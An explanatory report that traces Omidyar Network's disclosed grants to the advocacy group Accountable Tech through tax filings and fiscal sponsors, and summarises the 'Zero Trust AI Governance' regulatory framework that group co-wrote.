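# Omidyar Network's Funding of Accountable Tech and Its AI Policy Campaigns

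## Who are Omidyar Network and Accountable Tech?

Omidyar Network is a US philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. It makes grants to nonprofits and invests in companies, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of its main concerns since 2023. Accountable Tech was a US advocacy group that Nicole Gill and Jesse Lehrich started in 2020 to campaign for binding rules on large technology companies. It worked first on social media and later on AI, and has since closed. Omidyar Network was one of its funders. In August 2023, Accountable Tech published a policy framework, "Zero Trust AI Governance", with the AI Now Institute, a research group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group.

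The legal structures of Omidyar Network and Accountable Tech largely determine what outsiders can learn about money passing from the first to the second. Omidyar Network has two arms, only one of which must publish its grants. Accountable Tech was not a separate legal entity, so two larger nonprofits received its money and filed the tax returns.

### Omidyar Network

Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, a Q&A page on its website, describes a "hybrid structure" of a limited liability company (LLC) and a 501(c)(3) foundation. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a US charity or private foundation. Gifts to it are tax-deductible, and in return the law limits or bars its lobbying. Omidyar Network's 501(c)(3), Omidyar Network Fund, is a private foundation, so every year it must file a public return, Form 990-PF, that lists each grant it paid. The LLC is an ordinary business form, with no charitable exemption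 and no duty to publish a list of its grants.

On the same page, the organisation says it keeps the LLC because it can use it to invest in for-profit startups and in "501(c)(4) social welfare organizations", nonprofits that may lobby without a fixed limit and need not publish their donors' names. This is the best first-hand evidence of how Omidyar Network would pay a group like Accountable Tech, but it is a general statement and does not show which arm paid any particular grant. A private foundation may also give to a 501(c)(4) if it restricts the money to charitable purposes and monitors how the recipient spends it, though many foundations avoid such grants because of the paperwork.

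By its own count, Omidyar Network has committed more than $1.94 billion since 2004, and its average investment in 2023–2024 was $205,000. It does not accept unsolicited proposals. Its staff look for candidates through research, referrals and events. Programme and policy staff lead most funding decisions, and an investment committee reviews some awards, depending on their size and type. Omidyar Network says grantees have complete control over their programmes and "autonomy and independence" in their policies and public statements. Because it chooses whom to approach, it has presumably looked at a group's aims and liked them, but that does not amount to directing the group's work.

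The turn to AI began in the second half of 2023. Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AIs Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023), a strategy paper from September, promised money for civil society groups to develop audits and impact assessments, and for public and open-source alternatives to commercial systems. It also supported "norms, codes, and compacts" agreed among countries and within industry. These are softer than the binding rules Accountable Tech had demanded a month earlier, so the two organisations had similar outlooks but did not share a single programme.

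In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that a group of ten foundations, including Omidyar Network, would put more than $200 million into public-interest work on AI. Omidyar Network and Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* both carry the foundations' own account, which describes them as "collectively contributing" that sum. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative outlet, the foundations announced that they "have collectively committed" it. Neither wording makes clear how much was new money.

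Omidyar Network's own pledge followed on 5 December. In its announcement Omidyar Network (2023) described an initial $30 million for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and called the work part of the White House initiative, so it would be a mistake to add the $30 million to the $200 million. The money had three purposes:

- widening who takes part in debates about AI and in building it;
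- promoting competition and countering the concentration of power;
- helping workers share in the gains.

Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported the pledge as a choice to put immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones. The announcement named a handful of recipients, including AI Now, the auditing group Humane Intelligence and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation. Accountable Tech was not one of them, but its absence is weak evidence, since the names were offered as examples and $30 million would pay for nearly 150 investments at Omidyar Network's average award.

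Larger joint sums came later. In May 2024, Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation announced in *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024) that they had promised a combined $25 million for organisations working on equity in AI. In October 2025, ten funders launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that Omidyar Network co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) gives no breakdown by funder. The foundations give part of the money from their own portfolios and part through a shared pool. Of all these figures, only the $30 million is Omidyar Network's alone.

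Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, has been the public face of much of this. She was a senior vice president when the White House group formed. By June 2025, when The 19th (2025) profiled her, she was president and in charge of carrying out an updated mission on technology and equity. She succeeded Mike Kubzansky as chief executive in April 2026. The news comes from a single Associated Press story, *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (Pollard, 2026), published on 11 March, the day Omidyar Network announced the change. Other outlets reprinted the story, and a notice two weeks later from Jawando's law school, Carolina Law (2026), describes her new job in very similar terms. The copy published by Action News Jax (2026) discloses that the Associated Press receives money from Omidyar Network for its coverage of AI. This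 gives little reason to doubt the appointment, but the story's warm tone should be discounted somewhat.

Jawando told the Associated Press that Omidyar Network would put more effort into influencing state legislatures and consulting underrepresented communities. Pollard also reported that the organization would keep supporting advocates of technology regulation despite President Trump's executive order curtailing state AI rules. These plans are consistent with the policy priorities Omidyar Network published in 2025, which begin with curbing the power of large technology companies and also include public options for AI, research and infrastructure, safer digital experiences and protections for workers. Almost all of this policy work is in the United States.

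### Accountable Tech

Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* credits Gill with earlier national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defence of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Lehrich had been the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and, as Tech Policy Press' *Jesse Lehrich* notes, worked on the team that handled the campaign's response to Russian information operations. The mission they gave the group reflected those careers. It called for long-term structural reform to meet the "existential threat" that large technology companies posed to the "information ecosystem and democracy". They meant a political threat from social media, not the existential risk from advanced AI that Axios contrasted with immediate harms.

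Most of the group's work before it turned to AI followed from that. It campaigned against "surveillance advertising", which tracks people across the internet to target advertisements at them. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, it led an effort to persuade advertisers to stop spending there. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, it investigated how Google kept sensitive data about people seeking abortions. It also backed state laws that require online services to design their products with children's safety in mind.

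Some of this was practical research. In a study that Accountable Tech published in May 2025 with Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition, young adults posed as children on Instagram to test the "Teen Accounts" that Meta had promoted as safe. Every test account encountered content that Meta's own guidelines prohibited for teenagers. Much of the rest was press work. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in January 2025, the *New York Times*, *Newsweek*, *Politico* and many other outlets carried Gill's description of the decision as a gift to Trump and to extremists. Accountable Tech collected this coverage in its *Newsroom*. By then AI was also a regular subject, and the last item in the collection, from 1 July 2025, is a statement on the Senate's rejection of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

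Accountable Tech no longer operates. Its home page is now a farewell message, and in *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill writes that "after five years" the group decided to wind down and focus its efforts on Design It For Us. Her stated reason is that young people should lead the fight, and she does not mention money. The message is undated, but the group probably closed in the second half of 2025 or soon after, since it was founded in 2020 and its newsroom has no posts after 1 July 2025. The old staff page is still online and lists Gill as executive director, which can mislead readers who find it first.

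### North Fund and New Venture Fund

Accountable Tech worked through fiscal sponsors, so it could open and close without leaving a corporate record of its own. A fiscal sponsor is a registered nonprofit that houses a project with no separate legal existence, receives the project's money and files the tax returns. This spares a new group the cost and delay of setting up a company, a board and an accounts department. Legally, a gift to the project is a gift to the sponsor.

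Accountable Tech's main sponsor was North Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation in Washington that sponsors campaigns on subjects from paid family leave to voting rights. North Fund's *How We Work* reports that its projects supported eight ballot initiatives in 2020. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Accountable Tech among North Fund's projects and cites a record of the fund's trade names. InfluenceWatch is hostile to North Fund and describes it in loaded terms, but it takes its figures from tax returns. North Fund's 2021 return directly supports the link to Accountable Tech, since it records $148,359 in compensation to Lehrich as a "project advisor".

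A separate Accountable Tech Education Fund was housed at New Venture Fund, a 501(c)(3) charity that also sponsors projects. US advocacy groups commonly split their work this way. The charity can take tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants for research and public education, while the 501(c)(4) does the heavier lobbying. The sponsor keeps control of a project's money, at least on paper. New Venture Fund's *Scholarly Publishing and Academic Resources Coalition Project Charter* (2022), which governs an unrelated project on access to research, provides that New Venture Fund will "retain discretion and control over the funds" and hold them in a restricted fund for that project. The Education Fund's terms were probably much the same, since a charity that gave up such control would risk its tax status.

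The two sponsors also had business ties through Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy that provided services to both. North Fund paid it $551,809 in 2021. Conservative critics have long treated Arabella as the centre of a single hidden network. Arabella has since dissolved, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofits own its successor, Sunflower. The Chronicle also reports that the District of Columbia's attorney general investigated Arabella over alleged breaches of nonprofit tax law and found the accusations unfounded.

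### Following $100,000

Suppose that in 2023 Omidyar Network had decided to give Accountable Tech $100,000, about half its average award, and that the LLC had sent the money to North Fund. The LLC files no public list of grants, so no public filing by the LLC would show the gift. North Fund files a public Form 990, the return for tax-exempt organisations other than private foundations. An attached schedule gives the size of each large contribution, but a 501(c)(4) may leave out the contributors' names, so a reader would find at most an anonymous $100,000 contribution.

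Such a line doesn't identify the donor. North Fund's 2021 schedule, as InfluenceWatch transcribed it, lists four gifts of exactly $500,000 and four of exactly $200,000, all without names. InfluenceWatch could attribute only two of the larger entries, $12,870,870 from New Venture Fund and $1,136,250 from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, another 501(c)(4), because those two givers list their grants on their own returns. North Fund's reported spending wouldn't help either. Accountable Tech was part of North Fund, so North Fund had no grant to it to report and included the project's costs in its own totals. No public filing would therefore connect the $100,000 with both Omidyar Network and Accountable Tech. An outsider would have to rely on what the parties chose to publish, such as the grants database on Omidyar Network's website, where the Daily Caller News Foundation found more than $400,000 for Accountable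 Tech in 2023.

If Omidyar Network Fund, the private foundation, sent the same $100,000 to New Venture Fund for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, it would have to list the grant on its Form 990-PF, with the recipient, amount and purpose. The listed recipient would be New Venture Fund, so a search for "Accountable Tech" would find the grant only if the foundation had included that name in the purpose line. New Venture Fund's own return would not help, because a charity reports its large donors to the IRS but may remove their names from the public copy. A foundation that keeps its accounts by calendar year and takes the usual extension can also file as late as November of the following year, so the public might not see a grant from January 2023 until the end of 2024.

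Another funder, the Ford Foundation, used this charity route in October 2023, when it approved $200,000 for New Venture Fund. Ford's online grant record lists the purpose as core support for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, to build "public pressure for AI governance". Anyone who knew to look under New Venture Fund could find the grant's amount, dates and purpose.

Omidyar Network could also have paired each arm with the other sponsor. If the LLC had paid New Venture Fund, the grant would have gone to a charity but would not have appeared on any public list of the LLC's grants. Form 990-PF would have recorded a grant from the foundation to North Fund, even though North Fund is a 501(c)(4). Whether a filing names the giver therefore depends on which arm pays, regardless of which sponsor receives the money, so a search of Omidyar Network Fund's returns that finds nothing for Accountable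 Tech cannot show that no money moved.

The sponsors can also pass money to each other. In 2021, New Venture Fund gave North Fund $12.9 million, about 30 per cent of North Fund's revenue that year. Grantable's *North Fund*, a page on a commercial grants-data site, lists a further $5.74 million for 2022 under the label "civil rights, social action, advocacy". Transfers of that size are public, but such a broad label does not show which projects the money paid for or which donors to New Venture Fund supplied it.

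Humanity AI's shared pool poses the same problem on a larger scale. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity, is the pool's fiscal sponsor and makes the grants, so its tax returns can show who received money from the pool but not which of the ten funders supplied it. In September 2026 the initiative invited applications for $10 million of grants. Its *Open Call for Proposals* requires the lead organisation to be a 501(c)(3). If Accountable Tech had still been running, it would have had to apply through New Venture Fund, because North Fund could not have led the bid.

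## How much has Omidyar Network given Accountable Tech, and what can be checked?

Omidyar Network has disclosed that it approved $859,500 in grants to Accountable Tech between 2021 and October 2023. The figure combines a list on Omidyar Network's website with a news report about an earlier version of that list. Omidyar Network's foundation reports none of the money in its tax returns for 2022 or 2024, so the LLC probably paid most or all of it.

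### The disclosed grants

Omidyar Network's list of current investments shows two grants to "Accountable Tech, a project of North Fund", one of $100,000 approved on 1 September 2023 and one of $250,000 approved on 4 October 2023. The newest entry in this version of the list is from 7 March 2024. The list gives each grant's amount, geographic focus and approval date, but not its purpose.

Evidence of the earlier grants comes from *Mystery Solved*, an article that the conservative Washington Free Beacon published on 21 February 2023. On the Sunday before, the outlet found $509,500 in grants to Accountable Tech from 2021 and 2022 listed on the website. After it asked for comment on the Monday, it found only $209,500, dated 24 October 2022 and labelled "North Fund 2022 Accountable Tech P&P Project Funding", so $300,000 had disappeared. Omidyar Network's spokeswoman, Beth Kanter, confirmed that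 the organisation had funded the group. According to the outlet, she called the missing money a prior grant running from 2021 to 2022, so it was probably one award.

| Approved | Amount | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or 2022, exact date unknown | $300,000 (by subtraction) | Accountable Tech | Washington Free Beacon |
| 24 October 2022 | $209,500 | North Fund, for Accountable Tech | Washington Free Beacon |
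| 1 September 2023 | $100,000 | Accountable Tech, a project of North Fund | Omidyar Network |
| 4 October 2023 | $250,000 | Accountable Tech, a project of North Fund | Omidyar Network |
| **Total** | **$859,500** | | |

Double counting is unlikely because Omidyar Network approved the two 2023 grants more than six months after the Free Beacon's article, so the $509,500 cannot include them. The sum would be too high only if Omidyar Network had cancelled an older award and put the unspent money into a new one, and nothing suggests that it did.

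The total could more easily be too low than too high. Omidyar Network removes expired grants from its list, so an award that ended before February 2023 might have been removed before the Free Beacon checked the list. The October 2022 grant is missing from the 2024 version, though it may be on the separate list of prior grants that version links to. Later awards could also be missing, because the 2024 version stops more than a year before Accountable Tech's last press statement. No later award from Omidyar Network has come to light, but that is weak evidence that there was none.

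The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the same database, put the total at "over $400,000" as of September 2023, but the dated entries don't obviously add up to that figure. The October 2022 and September 2023 grants total $309,500, or $609,500 with the earlier $300,000. Replacing the September grant with the October 2023 one gives $459,500, but that grant had not yet been approved in September. "Over $400,000" is true of $609,500, but it would be an odd way to describe it. The dated entries deserve more weight than a rounded figure with no breakdown.

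All these sums are approved grants, which a funder may pay later or in parts. For example, the list shows a $250,000 grant to EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, approved on 12 December 2023. The foundation's tax return for 2024 records it as two payments of $125,000. There is no comparable public record of payments to Accountable Tech.

### Which arm paid?

The October 2022 grant is the easiest to check. Form 990-PF lists both grants paid and grants approved for future payment, so a foundation award from that month should appear in one of the two schedules. The 2022 return that Omidyar Network (2025) posted on its website lists $30.4 million in grants paid and $5.3 million approved for future payment. Neither schedule includes North Fund or Accountable Tech. The return does list three grants to New Venture Fund, which housed the Accountable Tech Education Fund, but they are for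 other projects: Social and Economic Justice Leaders, the Media Democracy Fund and the Tipping Point Fund.

An error in the website list is an unlikely explanation, because other entries match the return, such as $200,000 for the European consumers' organisation BEUC. If the Free Beacon transcribed the October 2022 entry correctly, some part of Omidyar Network other than the foundation made the grant, most likely the LLC.

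The evidence for the 2023 grants is less direct. Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024 lists $38.1 million in grants paid, none of it to North Fund or Accountable Tech. Its three grants to New Venture Fund are again for other projects. The foundation also answered "No" to the question of whether it had transferred cash to a non-charitable exempt organisation, a category that includes 501(c)(4) groups such as North Fund. This alone shows little about grants approved in 2023, because the foundation could have paid them in full before the end of that year.

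A schedule at the back of the return is more useful because it lists grants to organisations that are not public charities. A foundation generally has to report on such a grant every year until the recipient has accounted for the money. The 2024 schedule still includes $250,000 that the foundation gave in April 2023 to Connected by Data, a British group. If the foundation had given North Fund $250,000 that October, the grant would very likely have been open in 2024 and should be on the schedule, but it is not listed.

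The website list also includes a $200,000 grant to Demand Progress Action, another 501(c)(4) advocacy group, approved on 23 February 2024. Omidyar Network Fund did not report this grant for 2024, either as paid or as approved for later payment. Omidyar Network could evidently fund advocacy groups without the grants appearing in its foundation's returns, which fits its statement that the LLC lets it support 501(c)(4) organisations.

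The foundation's own returns for 2021 and 2023 would show whether it paid North Fund in those years. Without them, Grantable's page on North Fund offers a partial check. It compiles tax filings from 2020 to 2024, including those of some private foundations, and lists 31 funders, but not Omidyar Network Fund. Commercial databases miss filings, so this does not prove that the foundation never paid North Fund. The evidence that the LLC made the payments is strong for October 2022, fairly strong for 2023 and weakest for the earlier $300,000.

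The Omidyars could also have given money personally, but their published gifts show no sign of it. *2023 Omidyar Family 501(c)(4) Disclosures* (Omidyar, 2024) lists $31.2 million that the couple gave to five 501(c)(4) organisations in 2023. North Fund is not on that list or in the *Omidyar Family 501 (c)(4) Disclosures Archive (2019-2023)*. Omidyar Network makes its own 501(c)(4) gifts separately from the couple's, according to the 2023 statement.

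Most of the couple's 2023 total, $28.7 million, went to Democracy Fund Voice, a 501(c)(4) that shared directors with Omidyar Network Fund in 2022. Democracy Fund Voice gave North Fund $5.58 million in five grants in 2021 and 2022, according to Grantable, so Omidyar family money may have reached Accountable Tech's sponsor by a second route. Grantable gives the purposes of two of the grants, $780,000 for the Tech Justice Action Fund and $350,000 for the Defend Democracy Action Project. Neither mentions Accountable Tech, and there is no basis for adding any of this money to the $859,500.

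### Did the grants pay for the AI framework?

Omidyar Network approved its $100,000 grant to Accountable Tech 22 days after "Zero Trust AI Governance" came out on 10 August 2023, and the $250,000 grant 33 days after that. The approvals came too late to have prompted the framework, although Omidyar Network may have discussed the grants with the group before it was published. No disclosed grant is earmarked for the framework.

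Of the four awards, the October 2022 grant is the most likely to have supported the writing of the framework, because a grant lasting about a year would still have been running in summer 2023. Its label refers to a "P&P" project and does not mention AI. The money could have paid staff who also worked on the framework, but no public document shows that.

There is a better case that the later grants supported AI work after the release. The day after Omidyar Network approved the $250,000, it approved $150,000 for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and within three weeks it approved $200,000 for Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems. At the time, it was preparing the $30 million AI programme it announced in December. The timing suggests a link to AI, but the same list includes grants on other subjects from those weeks, and Accountable Tech was still campaigning about social media.

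Unlike Accountable Tech, AI Now received a disclosed grant shortly before the framework was released. Omidyar Network approved the $100,000 grant on 28 June 2023, six weeks before the release, and made it through AI Now's fiscal sponsor, Aspiration. The list also shows $150,000 for Aspiration on 17 November 2023, without naming a project. Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 return lists a $150,000 payment to Aspiration for AI Now. Both $150,000 entries are almost certainly the same grant, so counting them separately would overstate AI Now's funding.

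The return also records $200,000 approved for AI Now but not yet paid, which brings AI Now's disclosed total to $450,000. It lists the recipient as Amalgamated Charitable Foundation, apparently by mistake, since the address beside the name is Aspiration's and the recipient names in that table are shifted by one row. The June 2023 entry gives no purpose, so it is no better evidence than the grants to Accountable Tech that Omidyar Network commissioned the framework.

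EPIC does not appear in the website list or in the foundation's returns for 2022 and 2024. An expired grant from the LLC could be missing from all three, but the available records contain no evidence that EPIC had Omidyar Network funding when it co-wrote the framework.

The Ford Foundation's records are clearer about purpose. Ford gave the Accountable Tech Education Fund $200,000 to bring together advocates from technology, labour, climate and related fields. The twelve-month grant began in October 2023, so it also came after the framework, but Ford stated outright that it was paying for organising on AI. This makes the grant better evidence of a funder backing the group's AI campaigns than the larger sum Omidyar Network gave Accountable Tech that autumn.

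Ford was also a larger disclosed funder of AI Now than Omidyar Network. The Ford Foundation approved $300,000 in core support in March 2023 and another $275,000 in February 2024, for research on concentrated power in the technology industry and policy recommendations. The first award covered the months when the three groups prepared the framework. The case that Ford was behind "Zero Trust AI Governance" is at least as good as the case for Omidyar Network, but no document shows that either funder asked for the work.

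### The Twitter boycott and the edited list

Omidyar Network's support for Accountable Tech first drew attention because of a campaign against Elon Musk. In 2022, while Musk was buying Twitter, Accountable Tech and the progressive activist group UltraViolet organised a letter urging companies to stop advertising on the platform if he lifted bans on politicians such as Donald Trump. A coalition of activist groups sent major advertisers a similar letter that November. The Washington Free Beacon called Accountable Tech a "dark-money group" that had kept its donors secret for nearly a year, and presented Omidyar as one of the main forces behind the campaign.

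The charge of secrecy against Accountable Tech is partly fair, because the group had not named its donors and did not respond to the Free Beacon's questions. But the Free Beacon found these grants on Omidyar Network's own website, so "dark money" is a poor description of them, even if it fits the rest of Accountable Tech's funding.

The editing of the list complicates this defence. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the Accountable Tech funding disappeared from the list after its inquiry, as did grants to the Tech Oversight Project and Data for Progress, two groups that had criticised Musk. Kanter replied that Omidyar Network had removed expired funding the previous Friday, before the outlet got in touch. This timing conflicts with what the outlet saw over the weekend, unless the website was slow to show the update.

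Her explanation of the removals fits what happened later. By March 2024, the October 2022 grant had also disappeared from a page that described its contents as current investments. Meanwhile, Omidyar Network had listed two new grants to Accountable Tech and $150,000 for the Tech Oversight Project, which it is unlikely to have done if it were trying to hide these relationships. The inquiry may still have caused a routine clean-up to happen sooner.

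The Free Beacon's larger claim was that Omidyar had also given $2 million to at least six other organisations that targeted Musk. Its figures add up to about that: $900,000 for the Open Markets Institute, $400,000 for the Tech Oversight Project, $365,000 for Data for Progress, $200,000 for the Center for American Progress, $95,000 for Fight for the Future and $50,000 for UltraViolet. But these figures cover grants for any purpose, and most of the groups work on many subjects. For instance, one grant to the Center for American Progress in Omidyar Network's 2022 return is for its work on unions and labour relations. The $2 million therefore measures Omidyar Network's support for organisations that disliked Musk's takeover, not how much was spent on opposing it.

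On the boycott, Kanter said that Omidyar Network supports organisations that share its vision but does "not direct their day-to-day activities". A funder could still agree a campaign's goals in advance, or choose a group because it expects a certain kind of campaign. Omidyar Network approved the $209,500 grant three days before Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, and its earlier grant covered part of the period when Accountable Tech organised the first letter. Its money probably helped keep the group running during the boycott. There is no evidence that Omidyar Network ordered the campaign, or that the October grant was for it.

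Accountable Tech's ability to resist a funder's wishes would depend partly on how much it relied on that funder. A $250,000 award matters far more to a group that spends $500,000 a year than to one that spends $5 million. North Fund did not report Accountable Tech's budget separately, so the share that came from Omidyar Network is unknown.

### The investment in Anthropic

In 2024, Omidyar Network led a consortium of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Omidyar Network describes Anthropic as committed to transparency, accountability and safety, and says the investors are helping the company keep its social and mission commitments. It does not state how much it invested.

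It is also unclear which arm holds the Anthropic stake. Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 return does not list Anthropic among its itemised investments, but it reports mission-related investments only as a total of $17.7 million.

The investment gave Omidyar Network a financial interest in a company that the rules Accountable Tech sought would have bound, which is in principle a conflict of interest. An investor might want its grantees to be lenient toward Anthropic, or it might welcome strict rules that a safety-minded company could meet more cheaply than its rivals. The investment is unlikely to have motivated the known grants, since Omidyar Network approved the last of them in October 2023, before the year it invested. No public evidence shows that the investment affected Accountable Tech's positions. It counts against portraying Omidyar Network as simply hostile to the AI industry, because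 by the end of 2024 Omidyar Network had both funded campaigns to regulate large technology companies and invested in one of the leading AI developers.

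## What does the Zero Trust AI Governance framework propose?

"Zero Trust AI Governance" recommends that US lawmakers and federal agencies enforce existing laws against AI companies, ban certain practices outright and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. The text exists in almost identical wording as a web page, Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), and as a seven-page PDF, AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023).

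### DEF CON and self-regulation

Accountable Tech (2023) announced the framework on 10 August 2023, the day before a public red-teaming test of AI models at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In red teaming, testers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. The White House backed the test, and leading developers supplied their models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the organisers' count of 2,244 participants and lists models from eight developers. Mislove (2023), a White House official, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the organisers would pass the data to the companies to help them improve their models.

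The US government was then leaning towards letting AI companies regulate themselves. In July, seven companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House. These covered security testing before release and sharing information about risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), but nobody could enforce them. In CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, Ben Winters, an EPIC lawyer who helped write the framework, said the groups wanted to reverse the premise that companies can regulate themselves. In The Verge's *AI companies must prove their AI is safe, says nonprofit group* (2023), Jesse Lehrich explained the framework's timing by saying that AI was changing faster than Congress could pass laws and that members of Congress would soon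 leave to campaign.

The framework does not discuss red teaming. A year later, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objected that companies choose the tests and that red teaming looks for weaknesses without establishing whether a product works. CyberScoop reported that the DEF CON test exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market. That result supports red teaming as a way of finding faults, but not as a reason to trust the companies that had released the models.

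In cybersecurity, "zero trust" means that a network trusts no user or device until it has verified them. The framework never defines the term. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes it to mean that the government must constantly monitor AI companies and enforce rules on them. The framework's measures suggest a simpler meaning, that a company's assurances do not count as evidence. The comparison with cybersecurity is loose, because a network can check every login in a fraction of a second, while a review of an AI system could take months.

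### Enforce existing laws now

The groups start with existing laws because agencies can use them without waiting for Congress. They accuse industry leaders of praising slow-moving proposals, including a new AI agency, while continuing to release more powerful systems.

The framework calls on agencies to apply the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and similar laws whenever an AI tool automates unlawful discrimination. It also calls on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pursue scams, privacy abuses and false claims about AI products. The groups particularly favor one FTC remedy, forcing companies to delete algorithms that they trained on improperly obtained data. The framework also says the FTC and the Justice Department should act against anticompetitive conduct such as tying products together and exclusive dealing.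 CyberScoop noted that four federal bodies had already promised in April to use their existing powers against automated systems.

Liability for generative AI is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from lawsuits over content that other people post. The groups argue that it should not protect generative AI, which produces the content itself. Lehrich told The Verge that a bad restaurant review on Yelp differs from a chatbot "making up defamatory things". Few courts had ruled on the question, so the groups want policymakers to file amicus briefs (arguments from outsiders to a case) and statements of interest in suitable cases.

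Existing law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and the AI Now Institute later observed that large technology companies can treat the fines as a budgeted expense. The framework's other measures would need new legislation.

### Bright-line rules

A bright-line rule forbids or requires something outright, without weighing each case. The groups would ban five uses of AI:

- emotion recognition, or using biometrics to infer psychological states;
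- predictive policing;
- identifying people from a distance by their biometrics, for example by scanning faces in a public place;
- social scoring;
- leaving software alone to hire, fire or manage workers.

Zero Trust AI Governance also proposes banning certain uses of generative AI, including sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonating someone for gain or to cause harm.

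The framework next proposes limits on data. Companies could collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person had requested. They could not collect biometric data in education, workplaces, housing or hiring, and the law would forbid most secondary uses of personal data and most sharing with third parties. It would also ban surveillance advertising, which Accountable Tech campaigned against before it turned to AI. The groups expect these limits to help competition as well as privacy, because they attribute much of the largest companies' dominance to the data those companies hold.

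The proposal that would change the industry most is to bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. "Zero Trust AI Governance" names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three companies that have captured the cloud market, and argues that controlling the infrastructure while competing in AI distorts incentives and encourages them to rush products out. Read literally, the rule would make Google choose between its cloud business and its chatbot, and Microsoft between its cloud business and its investment in OpenAI. The groups cite earlier separations in railways, banking and telecommunications. The framework would also bar "gatekeepers" from favouring their own AI products or using business customers' private data to compete with those customers.

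### The burden of proof

For products not covered by a ban, the framework would shift the burden of proof to the company. This approach is modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. A drug company tests a compound on animals, applies for permission to test it on people, runs three phases of clinical trials and then applies to sell it. About one in ten drugs that enter trials win approval, and monitoring continues after approval. The groups call this process a "helpful guidepost" but say that AI governance must be faster and more flexible.

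Before releasing a system, an AI company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee and its plans to reduce them. It would also have to show that the system works as advertised and meets the standards of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document that covers safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and human alternatives. Regulators could demand further tests or changes before approving the system. After approval, a public version of the documentation would go into a federal database.

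Once the system was in use, the company would have to tell people they were dealing with AI, explain the system's main parameters and describe any opt-out or human alternative. It would have to assess the effects on civil rights and privacy every year and give independent auditors full access to the system and its data. It would also have to accept complaints, report serious risks quickly and, for generative AI, follow standards for labelling the origin of media.

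### Example: an automated hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to use a software company's tool for scoring job applications. Federal agencies could act under existing law. If the tool unlawfully screened out disabled applicants, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could pursue the case under the Americans with Disabilities Act. If the software company falsely advertised the tool as free of bias, the FTC could pursue the company for deception.

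Congress would then have to pass the bans, after which the supermarket could not let the tool hire or reject people with no human involved. The software company would have to remove any feature that judged an applicant's enthusiasm from a recorded interview, because the framework bans both emotion recognition and the processing of biometric data in hiring. In most cases, neither company could reuse the applications for another purpose or pass them to others.

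That would leave a tool that advises a human recruiter, and the software company would need approval to release it. The company might test whether the tool marks down people with career gaps, record what it did about the problem and show that the scores predict what the company claims in its advertising. A regulator could ask for more evidence or for changes. When the supermarket began using the tool, applicants would have to receive notice of it, an explanation of the main factors in their scores and details of any human alternative. An independent audit would follow each year, and the software company would have to report serious risks as it found them.

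The framework says that each company's obligations should suit its role in the supply chain, but not how the two companies would share these duties. If the supermarket chose managers with a tool approved for choosing shop assistants, the comparison with medicines would suggest that the supermarket is responsible, since drug companies are not liable for a prescriber's negligence. But a doctor must act in the patient's interest, and a recruiter has no such duty to applicants. The AI Now Institute later identified this as an important difference between AI and medicine, since the people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects.

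### Outright rules or case-by-case assessment?

The groups prefer outright rules to auditing mainly because AI companies, which have most of the relevant staff and data, would largely define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. The groups write that systems built on auditing, especially by the company itself or a contractor it hires, "may be strong on paper" but tend to strengthen large firms, overburden small ones and weaken enforcement. A ban leaves less to dispute because the government doesn't have to prove harm. To enforce the ban on predictive policing, for example, it would only have to show that a police department used such a system.

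This reasoning is most convincing when almost every use of a technique is objectionable, but some of the proposed bans are broader than that. The ban on inferring psychological states from biometrics has no medical exception, so it could cover a tool that detects depression in a patient's voice. Yet the groups cite a tool for spotting early signs of disease as an example of a system that should go through testing. The ban on "fully automated" hiring is too narrow, since an employer could avoid it by having a recruiter click "approve" on every score. Regulators would then have to judge case by case how much human involvement was enough.

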